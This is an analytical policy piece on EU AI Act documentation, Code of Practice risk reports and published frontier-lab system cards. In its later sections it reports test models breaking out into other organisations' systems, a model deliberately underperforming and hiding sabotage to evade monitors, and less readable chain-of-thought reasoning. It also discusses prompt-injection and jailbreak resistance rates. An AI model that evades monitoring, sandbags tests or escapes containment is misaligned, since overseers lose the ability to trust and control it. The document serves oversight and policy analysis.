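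However, open weights do not reveal everything that Annex XI requires, such as how the developer selected the data, how much compute it used or why it made its main design choices. The Act exempts ordinary open models despite these gaps, but not those with systemic risk. There is a strong case for this limit, because regulators most need this information for the models that could do the most harm, and a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

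A small increase in training compute can end the exemption. A developer that releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to prepare technical documentation, but if training took slightly more than 10^25 FLOP, the developer must have both sets ready, along with the additional safety documentation.

### What developers write on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest platform for sharing AI models, and most repositories there have a "card", a page where the developer describes the contents. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) studied how often developers mention the AI Act on the platform. They collected all public models, datasets and demo applications created up to 2 September 2026, a month after enforcement began. This gave them about 4.2 million cards, a million discussions and more than 70 million commits (records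 of changes to files).

They searched this material for the Act's names and number, and two people independently labelled the 3,332 matches. Their labels agreed in 96% of cases, and they settled the rest by discussion. More than half the matches were irrelevant or not in English. Many of these were for the abbreviation "AIA", which is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

Relevant mentions remained on 1,394 cards, about one in 3,000, and in 41 discussions and 132 commits. Of the 1,012 model cards among them, 955 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a paragraph. Some developers declared that their model complied, while others told users in the EU that they were responsible for complying. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues concluded that such statements focus more on who is responsible than on how anyone complies.

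In nine cards, developers claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One of these developers mistook the Commission's rule of thumb of 10^23 FLOP for a threshold in the Act. Users alleged violations in 15 discussion threads, but one user had opened ten of them.

The low count is weak evidence of non-compliance. The researchers didn't determine which models the Act covers, and many repositories on the platform hold small models or light adaptations that fall outside it. A card can also contain everything in Annex XI without mentioning the Act. The content of the mentions is more informative than their number, because a downstream firm can't check compliance from a statement that says only "this model complies".

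The researchers suspect that many developers rely on the open-source exemption without qualifying for it. They cite Stalnaker and colleagues, who found that only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declare a licence in machine-readable form. A developer that publishes no licence cannot meet the exemption's first condition. The researchers recommend that Hugging Face provide templates and automatic checks, which would at least identify what is missing from a vague declaration.

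### A hospital software firm

Suppose a firm builds software on the 150-billion-parameter model above to summarise patient records and draft discharge letters. The provider has signed the Code and offers the model only through an online interface. The firm can learn from the Form whether the provider permits medical use, how long a record it can submit and which tools it needs to connect its software. It can also learn what types of data the model was trained on, such as crawled websites and user data, and in general terms how the provider cleaned the data.

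The firm does not automatically learn whether the data included much medical text. The Form has a field for subject areas, with healthcare among its examples, but only the authorities may see it. The same restriction applies to information about measures against bias, which matter to a hospital whose patients differ in age, sex and ethnicity. The firm can request both as additional information by arguing that they affect how well the model will work in its product. The provider must then reply within 14 days, though it may withhold trade secrets.

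A request for the amount of training compute is harder to justify, unless the firm plans to retrain the model heavily. It would itself become a provider if it used more than a third of the original compute, which it cannot calculate without the original figure. The European Commission has a fallback for this case: a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 if it is not. For this model, those limits correspond to the following amounts of new training text:

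3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 1.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3.7 trillion tokens

3.3 × 10^22 ÷ (6 × 1.5 × 10^11) ≈ 37 billion tokens

A firm that fine-tunes a model on a billion tokens of clinical notes is safely below both limits. A firm that uses 100 billion tokens would need to know which limit applies, but the Commission has not published the list of systemic-risk models needed to determine this.

If the provider refuses to supply the required documentation, the firm can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). It must give its name, explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The Commission treats complaints confidentially, but a small firm may hesitate to report a supplier it depends on. It may also struggle to show that documentation is incomplete when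 it has never seen the full version.

The Form has no field for error rates or resistance to attack, so even with every downstream item, the firm would not know how often the model invents a diagnosis, omits an allergy or follows an instruction hidden in a patient's file. The firm has to test its own product on realistic records, in the languages its hospitals use, and repeat the tests when the provider changes the model. For risks beyond its product, such as the model helping someone carry out a cyberattack, the firm depends on what the provider publishes voluntarily, because the full risk assessment goes to the AI Office.

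### Which items bear on systemic risk

Training compute bears most directly on systemic risk, but for models above 10^25 FLOP the AI Office should already have the figure from the provider's notification. The Form is more useful for models just below the threshold, because the AI Office may have to request the figure when it considers designating one of them.

The description of training can reveal where a model's abilities come from. Providers must explain their methods, their main design choices and what they trained the model to optimise for. As in the training summary, they must also describe the models that generated any synthetic data. But the recommended length is only 400 words for the training process and 200 for the reasons behind it. A provider could mention in that space that it trained a model to find software flaws, but would have far too little room to show how good the model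 became at finding them.

How a model is distributed affects who can misuse it and whether the provider can intervene. The Form distinguishes access to the weights from access through an interface that the provider controls. A user who has the weights can remove safeguards and keep running the model after the provider has withdrawn it. The Form has no field for the number of users, although the Act's definition of systemic risk includes a model's reach.

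Among the other items, licences and integration instructions help product developers, and details of how the provider obtained its data help to enforce copyright law. The energy figures mainly concern the environment, but they also provide another check on compute. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the chips alone would use up to 7,000 megawatt-hours in the 42-day training run above. For everyday use, Oliver and Bommasani require only the compute for a benchmark task, because energy use depends on more than the model. The Commission may still adopt binding methods for measuring compute and energy. Until it does, each provider uses and explains its own methods, which makes comparisons between companies less reliable.

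Surprisingly, the Form has no field for the results of a model's evaluation, even though Article 53(1)(a) expressly includes them in the technical documentation. Annex XI describes evaluation results only in its second section, which applies to systemic-risk models and also covers adversarial testing and system architecture. The Code covers that section's material in its Safety and Security chapter.

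## The safety report that the AI Office receives with each leading model

A signatory must give the AI Office a safety assessment, called the Model Report, for each systemic-risk model it releases. The report includes the evaluation results that the Model Documentation Form leaves out. The signatory follows the method in its Framework, so a reader of the report needs the Framework too.

Signatories use these documents to show that they fulfil three of the duties in Article 55(1) of the Act: to evaluate the model (point a), to assess and reduce systemic risks (point b) and to secure the model and its hardware (point d). The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's rules for both documents, with a statement by the experts who drafted the rules.

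### The Framework

Under its Framework, a company must assess four risks for every model: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to privacy, critical infrastructure or democratic processes.

Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to set tiers for each of the four risks. The company defines each tier by measurable model capabilities and describes the safeguards it will need once a model reaches that tier. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities, so that the company plans safeguards before it needs them. The Code does not prescribe the number of tiers or where they begin.

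*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from the AI-testing research group METR, sketches a cyber tier for models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, a company would need security that stops most attackers from stealing it. Before offering the model to others, the company would check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be sufficient.

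The Framework must also estimate when the company will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. Suppose its best model can solve two-hour hacking challenges half the time, and the next tier starts at eight hours. Reaching that tier requires two doublings, so if each takes four to seven months, the company would forecast the new tier in 8 to 14 months. It must state its assumptions and uncertainties, and it may use surveys or forecasts produced with other providers. The forecast gives the AI Office early warning, and the office can later compare it with events. If a company's models keep reaching tiers earlier than forecast, its safeguards may not be ready in time.

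Under Measure 1.2, the company runs quick, often automated tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. It chooses these points itself and must justify them. In METR's example, the trigger points include every doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and come before new teams get access or the model gets new tools. The company also carries out a full assessment before release. It identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Measure 4.2 allows the company to continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

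A Framework may contain a "marginal-risk" clause, which covers cases where the company considers going further because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office raised these clauses with signatories on 17 July 2026 and told them to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The usual argument for such a clause is that one more dangerous model adds little to the existing risk. But if every company argues this way, each can justify its own release by pointing to another's while the total risk keeps rising.

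The Framework must also describe who is responsible for systemic risk. Commitment 8 of the Code sets out an arrangement that the AI Office will presume adequate. A board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research and products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or products. Internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate, tell the board whether the risk management works. The roles are separated so that a head of product who wants to release on time is not the only senior person judging whether the release is safe.

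The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in late October, finds that this part of Commitment 8 most needs clarification and gives companies a detailed checklist for it. The advice draws on the Code's wording and purpose, general principles of EU law, and practice in other safety-critical industries. The report also covers the related duties to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture.

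Measure 1.3 requires a review of the Framework at least every 12 months after release, or sooner if, for instance, a serious incident suggests that it no longer works. The review must record every time the company did not follow the Framework, and why. Under Measure 1.4, the AI Office receives the Framework and every update without redactions. The Code does not list the review among the documents that the company sends automatically, so the AI Office may have to request the record of those lapses.

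### The Model Report, item by item

The Code divides the contents of the Model Report into five measures, and a sixth governs updates. Each helps the AI Office answer a different question:

| Measure | Main contents | Question about systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | Architecture, training, abilities, uses, versions, intended behaviour | What has the company built, and how should it behave? |
| 7.2 | Reasons for release and conditions that would void them | Why is the risk acceptable, and when would it stop being so? |
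| 7.3 | Risk estimates, test results, sample outputs | How likely and how severe is the harm? |
| 7.3 | Safeguards and security | What prevents the harm, and how could that fail? |
| 7.3 | Plans for the next six months | Which risks are coming? |
| 7.4 | Reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers | Do independent experts agree? |
| 7.5 | Technical developments that change the risk landscape | Do existing methods of managing risk still work? |
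| 7.6 | Updates | Does the assessment still hold? |

The description under Measure 7.1 includes the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message) and the principles the model should follow when instructions conflict. The AI Office can judge the model's behaviour against both. If a model deceives a tester, for example, the Office can check whether the model was following its instructions.

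Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why the risks of releasing the model are acceptable, explain its safety margin and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Suppose a company argues that its model poses an acceptable biological risk because filters block nearly all requests for help with dangerous viruses. Its case would fail if someone published a reliable way around the filters or stole the model's weights. The company can't easily dismiss these conditions later, because Measure 7.6 requires it to update the report when one of them occurs. The company must also describe how it decided to release the model and whether outside evaluators or governments influenced the decision.

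The evidence comes under Measure 7.3. The company estimates the probability and severity of each risk, but it may do so in words, such as "moderate", or in numbers, such as a percentage and an amount of damage in euros. Two companies' estimates may therefore be impossible to compare. The test results are more concrete, although they also need context. Suppose a company gives its model the eight-hour hacking challenges from METR's example and obtains these invented results:

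| Who attempted the challenges | Share solved |
|---|---|
| Released model, with all safeguards | 2% |
| Model without safeguards, simple prompts | 24% |
| Model without safeguards, fully elicited | 43% |
| Human experts, eight hours each | 50% |

The model first scores 24%, and the tier starts at 50%. Testers can often raise a model's score by giving it better tools, more computing time or further training. This is called elicitation, and here it raises the score to 43%. The Code requires companies to elicit a model at least as well as the attackers they are worried about could, and to guard against a model that deliberately underperforms in tests. If the company uses a safety margin of ten percentage points, it must treat the model as having reached the tier, because 43% is within ten points of 50%. Readers need the human baseline to judge whether 43% is trivial or alarming.

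The Model Report must also compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when fully elicited. In the example, ordinary users can achieve 2% while the safeguards hold, and a thief with the weights could achieve roughly 43%. Because the gap is large, the case for release depends on the safeguards, so the Code requires more thorough tests of how well they withstand attack.

The case therefore also depends on security, the subject of Article 55(1)(d). The company must name the attackers it intends to keep out and describe how. These attackers must include at least dishonest insiders and a criminal group equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and €1 million to spend. A state intelligence service could have far greater resources, but the Code covers such attackers only if the company expects them. AI models count as possible insiders, so the measures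 include sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download.

The plans for the next six months describe how the company intends to develop the model further, including with the help of other AI models, and how later models may differ. Together with the Framework's forecast, they show the AI Office when the company expects to reach the next tier and which techniques and safeguards it plans to use.

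Under Measure 7.4, the report must also include any available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers. Signatories must have qualified outsiders test the model for systemic risks unless it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". They are also exempt if they searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case, they must allow for the additional uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

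### Five random samples

Measure 7.3 requires at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. A score alone does not show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, refused the task or was using a broken tool.

If a share p of all outputs shows a fault, the probability that n random samples include at least one faulty output is:

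P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a fault in 2% of outputs and five samples, this gives:

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.096

The AI Office would have about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. To raise the chance to 95%, the probability of missing it, 0.98^n, must fall to 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

The Office would therefore need 149 samples. The number depends heavily on how common the fault is:

| Share of outputs with the fault | Chance that five samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
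|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 2% | 10% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

Five samples will usually expose a tool that crashes in half of all attempts, but are likely to miss rare behaviour such as deception, which may be more important. Five clean samples are also weak evidence that a model is sound. Even if 45% of its outputs were faulty, five random ones would all be clean about 5% of the time.

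The full Model Report contains more than five samples. Thirty evaluations with five samples each would yield 150, enough for a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 2% of outputs in every evaluation. If the fault appears in only one evaluation, the chance remains 10%, because only five of the samples come from that evaluation. These figures also assume that the company chose the samples at random and that the reader recognises the fault, which may be difficult in a long record of a model's work.

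The Code has two remedies. The company must include any individual record that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if it was not in the random draw. The AI Office can also ask afterwards for a "sufficiently large number" of random samples. The office should first decide how rare a fault it wants to detect. As a rule of thumb, three divided by the fault rate gives the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of catching the fault at least once.

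The AI Office can request much more under Measure 10.1, including detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations, safeguards and, as far as the company knows, the AI systems that use the model. Signatories must keep these records for at least ten years after release. They must also be able to document their key decisions on risk and justify the methods they present as best practice or state of the art, but they need not compile this material until the Office asks. If a company refuses, the Office can use its legal power to demand documents. That power also applies to providers that have not signed the Code.

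### Discoveries that affect other models

Measure 7.5 covers developments that may change the risks of more than one model. One example in the Code is a new scaling law, a regular relationship between a model's performance and an input such as data or compute. Discovering one could help developers find a cheaper way to make models more capable. A much more efficient architecture could do the same, and could give models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold abilities that the Act's drafters expected only above it. The Code also mentions better methods for distributed training, which could let developers spread a large training run across several smaller data centres, making it harder to notice.

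Its remaining example concerns how readable a model's reasoning is. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor these steps for signs of deception or other harmful plans. If a new training method makes the steps less readable to humans, this safeguard weakens at every company that adopts the method.

The Commission has already requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about a similar problem, according to a report by the news service Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The request concerned claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If the claims are true, the companies should have reported the problem to the AI Office under Measure 7.5 without being asked. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because the full Model Reports are confidential.

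### One model's deadlines

Imagine a signatory that is planning its first systemic-risk model. On 1 February 2027, it calculates that the main training run will exceed 10^25 FLOP. If it uses all the time it has, its calendar looks like this:

| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The company learns that the model will cross the threshold |
| 15 February | It notifies the Commission, on the last permitted day |
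| 15 March | It approves its Framework, four weeks after the notification |
| 22 March | It gives the AI Office the Framework, five business days later |
| 7 September | It releases the model; the Model Report is due |
| 28 September | It delivers the full Model Report, after a delay of 15 business days |
| 29 November | It approves an updated report on a version that can control a web browser |
| 1 December | It releases that version |
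| 6 December | It gives the AI Office the updated report, five business days after approval |
| 6 June 2028 | The next six-monthly update is due |

The Framework must also be ready at least two weeks before release. This doesn't change the deadline here, but if the company notified the Commission on 1 June and released the model on 22 June, the Framework would be due on 8 June, three weeks earlier than under the four-week rule.

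The company can delay the Model Report only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, and it must immediately send an interim report. The interim report contains the reasons for release and any new information required under Measure 7.5, but it need not include the test results, the samples or the outside evaluators' reports. From 7 to 28 September, people in the EU could therefore use the model while the AI Office had the company's conclusions but not the evidence for them. The company must still finish its risk assessment before release, so the delay only gives it more time to write up and deliver the results.

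The December update leaves a smaller gap. Because the company itself decided to add the browser, it must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before customers can use the new version. But the AI Office may receive the update after the release, in this case five days later. When the change comes from outside, such as when researchers publish a way around the safeguards, the company must update its report within "a reasonable amount of time".

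A company must provide six-monthly updates only for its most capable models on the market. It can skip an update if the model has not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it at the top of the range in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk.

### A report written by the company it assesses

The company that wants to release the model chooses the risk tiers, runs most of the tests and writes the argument that the risk is acceptable. The third draft of the Code, published by the European Commission (2025) in March, left out performance indicators, which could have limited this discretion, and sharpened the reporting duties instead. Fixed targets would have become outdated quickly, but without them the AI Office has to judge each company's argument individually.

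*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper by the research organisation GovAI, finds that companies' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The evaluations also focus on the standard release and pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give selected users special access and may change the risk considerably. In the hacking example, a vetted user who received the version without safeguards would have a model that solves 43% of the challenges, not 2%. GovAI also finds that regulators have little insight into how companies respond to worrying results.

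Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that safety also depends on judgements about what "safe" means, when a test is conclusive and when to stop testing. In her view, nobody compels companies to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing them. Her criticism goes somewhat too far for signatories, since Measure 7.2 requires them to explain how they decided to proceed and Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of key decisions. A common taxonomy would still help the AI Office compare the explanations.

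The Code relies mainly on outside evaluators to address this problem, but the AI Office receives their reports only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A company could therefore attach a favourable report and leave out a critical one that its contract keeps confidential. It would still have to describe the evaluators' access and resources, or have the evaluators send this information directly to the Office, which might then ask what they found. The Code also requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to the model after its release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow the agreed rules.

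The AI Office is working on a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 organisations discussed the system on 15 July 2026 and suggested ways to score financial and management independence. An evaluator that depends on repeat contracts from a few large developers may hesitate to publish an unwelcome result, even if its staff are highly qualified.

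Some organisations want the authorities to do more of the checking themselves. Uuk reports that the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI policy, pointed out in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission seeks expert advice on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models, which suggests that the AI Office is at least considering closer access.

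### Models in use before release

A company must submit the Model Report when it places a model on the market, but it may have used the model internally for months by then. The legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Anthropic's staff also seem to have worked with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 before customers could, and OpenAI's staff with GPT-5.5. A company can even keep a model for itself permanently, for example to help design its successors, and never have to submit a Model Report on it.

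A company's internal use of a model can be risky even if no customer has access to it. A model that works on the company's code or trains other models may have broad access to internal systems and little human supervision. It may also speed up the development of more capable models, and the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use. Two exemptions suggest that it may not. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

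There are good arguments on the other side. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. In guidelines quoted by METR, the European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run and requires providers to assess risk continuously from then on. It is also hard to argue that a model is only being tested when it writes much of a company's software, or that it was developed solely for science when the company plans to sell it.

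The dispute gained practical importance in the summer of 2026, when models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Lawyers cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, argue that the research exemption places testing outside the Act. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission will have to take a position on this question if it opens formal proceedings, which Stanciuc reports could happen in December 2026 or January 2027.

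The Code requires signatories to manage these risks before release, even though no Model Report is due yet. They must run tests at the trigger points, protect unreleased weights, and stop development or internal use if they find the risk unacceptable. The AI Office can learn about an upcoming model from the Framework's forecast and from the six-month plans in the reports on earlier models. The Model Report must later describe how the company has used the model, including to develop and monitor other models. If the imaginary company's staff began using its model in June, the AI Office would read about it in September.

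By contrast, California's law SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, as Pistillo notes. METR's example Framework, which combines the Californian and European rules, has a separate section for reports on internal use. The EU could close much of the gap by requiring an interim Model Report before a company first uses a new model widely among its own staff.

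### Lighter duties for "similarly safe" models

A signatory can skip some of the work for a model that is no more dangerous than an existing one, which the Code calls the safe reference model. The new model must not create materially different ways for harm to occur. It must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The signatory must also know of no other reason to expect materially greater risk, and must have enough information about the reference model to compare the two.

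If the model qualifies, the company does not have to use outside evaluators or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the six-monthly updates also end. The company must still send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model qualifies.

This makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of a model that the company has already examined thoroughly, but it is less convincing when the reference model has had little scrutiny. A model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

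Small increases can also add up. If each of five successive models scores one point higher than the last, and the company uses each as the reference for the next, the fifth scores five points above the original. The Code allows only differences that do not materially increase the risk, but it does not clearly require a comparison with the first model in the chain. The AI Office could prevent this drift by asking for that comparison. If a reference model later loses its status, for instance because new evidence shows it is dangerous, the company has six months to find another or carry out the work it skipped.

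### The drafters' defence

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names nine independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs for the safety chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they acknowledge "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but call the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. The Code justifies the lighter duties by the principle of proportionality, under which companies should match their effort to the risk and need not repeat assessments that are still valid.

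The drafters did not expect the reports to be enough on their own. They recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and making emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to set up a protected channel for whistleblowers, create a unit to follow technical developments, and hire many more experts. Whistleblowers could be especially useful for checking a Model Report, because an employee may know that the company left out a bad test result when neither the AI Office nor an outside evaluator has reason to suspect it.

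They also wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier to contest. If that happens and the threshold stays the same, the AI Office will receive long reports on many models that are no longer among the most advanced and have less time to examine the leading ones.

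## What the largest providers publish about the risks of their models

The AI Office receives the full Framework and Model Report. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories publish summaries of both "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the safeguards and the risk assessment results. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

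Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides what is necessary. In practice the signatory decides first, because it controls the documents. The AI Office can disagree when it checks whether the signatory follows the Code. A signatory that considers a summary unnecessary doesn't have to announce this or publish its reasons, although the Office can ask for them. The measure also sets no deadline, so a summary could appear months after the model.

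On a narrow reading, publication is hardly ever necessary, since the AI Office already has the full report and can act on it. On a broader reading, publication also matters because outsiders can help assess and reduce risk. A hospital's security team can prepare for a model that finds software flaws if the team knows the model exists, and an independent biologist may notice that a test was too easy. The Code's introductory recitals support the broader reading, because they stress cooperation with researchers, civil society and companies that build on the model. The Code also allows a company to deliver its Model Report to the AI Office through a public link.

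### Two companies' system cards

The leading American developers already publish long system cards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The previous card, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dates from 3 September.

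Both companies also publish the company-wide policies behind the cards: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Outsiders cannot tell how closely these policies match the Frameworks that the AI Office holds.

The table compares the companies' public documents with the contents of a Model Report:

| Model Report item | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
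|---|---|---|
| Architecture, training method and data | Mostly missing | Mostly missing |
| Versions and how their safeguards differ | Public | Public |
| Reasons for release | Summarised; longer argument in a separate risk report | Summarised |
| Safety margins, and conditions that would void the reasons | Partly public, as a list of limitations | Partly public, as warnings about monitoring |
| Test results | Many public | Many public |
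| Random samples of inputs and outputs | Missing; selected examples instead | Missing; selected examples instead |
| Safeguards and security | Summarised | Summarised |
| Plans for the next six months | Mostly missing | Missing |
| Outside evaluators' findings | Summarised | Summarised; one evaluator published its own report |
| Developments that affect other models | Partly public | Partly public |

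The largest gap is in the description of the model. OpenAI describes the data for GPT-6 Astra in a single sentence, which mentions diverse datasets and filtering to reduce personal information. A paragraph on reinforcement learning (training by reward) follows, but it could describe any of the company's reasoning models. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of the original Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the training section of the new card. Without parameter counts or compute figures, readers cannot tell how much of a model's improvement came from scale.

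### Why the companies consider the risk acceptable

Anthropic presents its fullest case in a separate document, its *Risk Report* (2026), which it published in August with redactions. The report divides its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, into eight numbered claims, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can identify the claim they reject. For example, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

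The report also lists ways the argument could fail. Models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, their abilities might change suddenly with scale, or they might recognise tests more often than the company thinks. This list comes close to the conditions that Measure 7.2 requires in a Model Report. One section contains Claude's review of the assessment, which is no substitute for an independent review because Anthropic developed Claude.

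The Fable 5.2 card describes only how the alignment risk has changed since the last assessment, so a reader also needs that assessment. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that this risk remains "low", but he is more critical of how the company decides whether a model has crossed one of its capability thresholds. He says Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then makes a judgement without having explained what result would have changed it.

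In one biology exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on a scenario involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants believed they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos. But no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged how new or important an idea was.

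The published results show that the model saves experts much more time than its predecessor did, but that its plans remain hard to carry out. Readers can't tell from them how far the model is from Anthropic's next biological threshold, or whether saving 30 working days or scoring 5 for feasibility would have been enough to cross it. Mowshowitz agrees that this model has not crossed the threshold, but doubts that the method will reveal in advance when a later model will.

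He rejects Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, which the company had updated in August. He cites a METR estimate that AI speeds up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Changing a threshold as knowledge improves may be justified, but a company that both sets the threshold and measures the model should publish the old and new versions side by side, with the results under each.

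OpenAI rates its models for biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The levels that matter most are "High" and the more serious "Critical". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra and Sol are both rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, while only Astra is rated High for self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

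This is probably the most important fact about risk in either company's cards. It means the release depends on the safeguards. OpenAI describes encryption of the model's stored versions, stricter isolation, and monitoring of every task in which the model uses tools. The company also required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before making it widely available to its own staff. It paused any work that did not meet the new rules. These descriptions show what kinds of protection exist, but not how often each one fails.

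### Reading the published test results

Many of the numbers in the cards compare a model with its predecessor. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That is useful evidence of progress, but if the earlier rate was far too high, half of it may still be unacceptable. Judging the risk also requires knowing the absolute rate and the harm each failure could do.

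Even a very good absolute rate can mislead. One danger for AI agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. In OpenAI's tests of such attacks, the share that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate thus fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, to about an eighteenth of its former level. If each attempt has an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is:

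1 − 0.9979^1000 ≈ 0.88

Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a company can block an account after the first few. The figure still shows why a single average is not enough for an agent that reads thousands of pages a day. In a separate test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt within a given budget, which is a better guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

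The cards contain some unwelcome results. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors in tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI notes that it had mostly instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that in other tests Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor.

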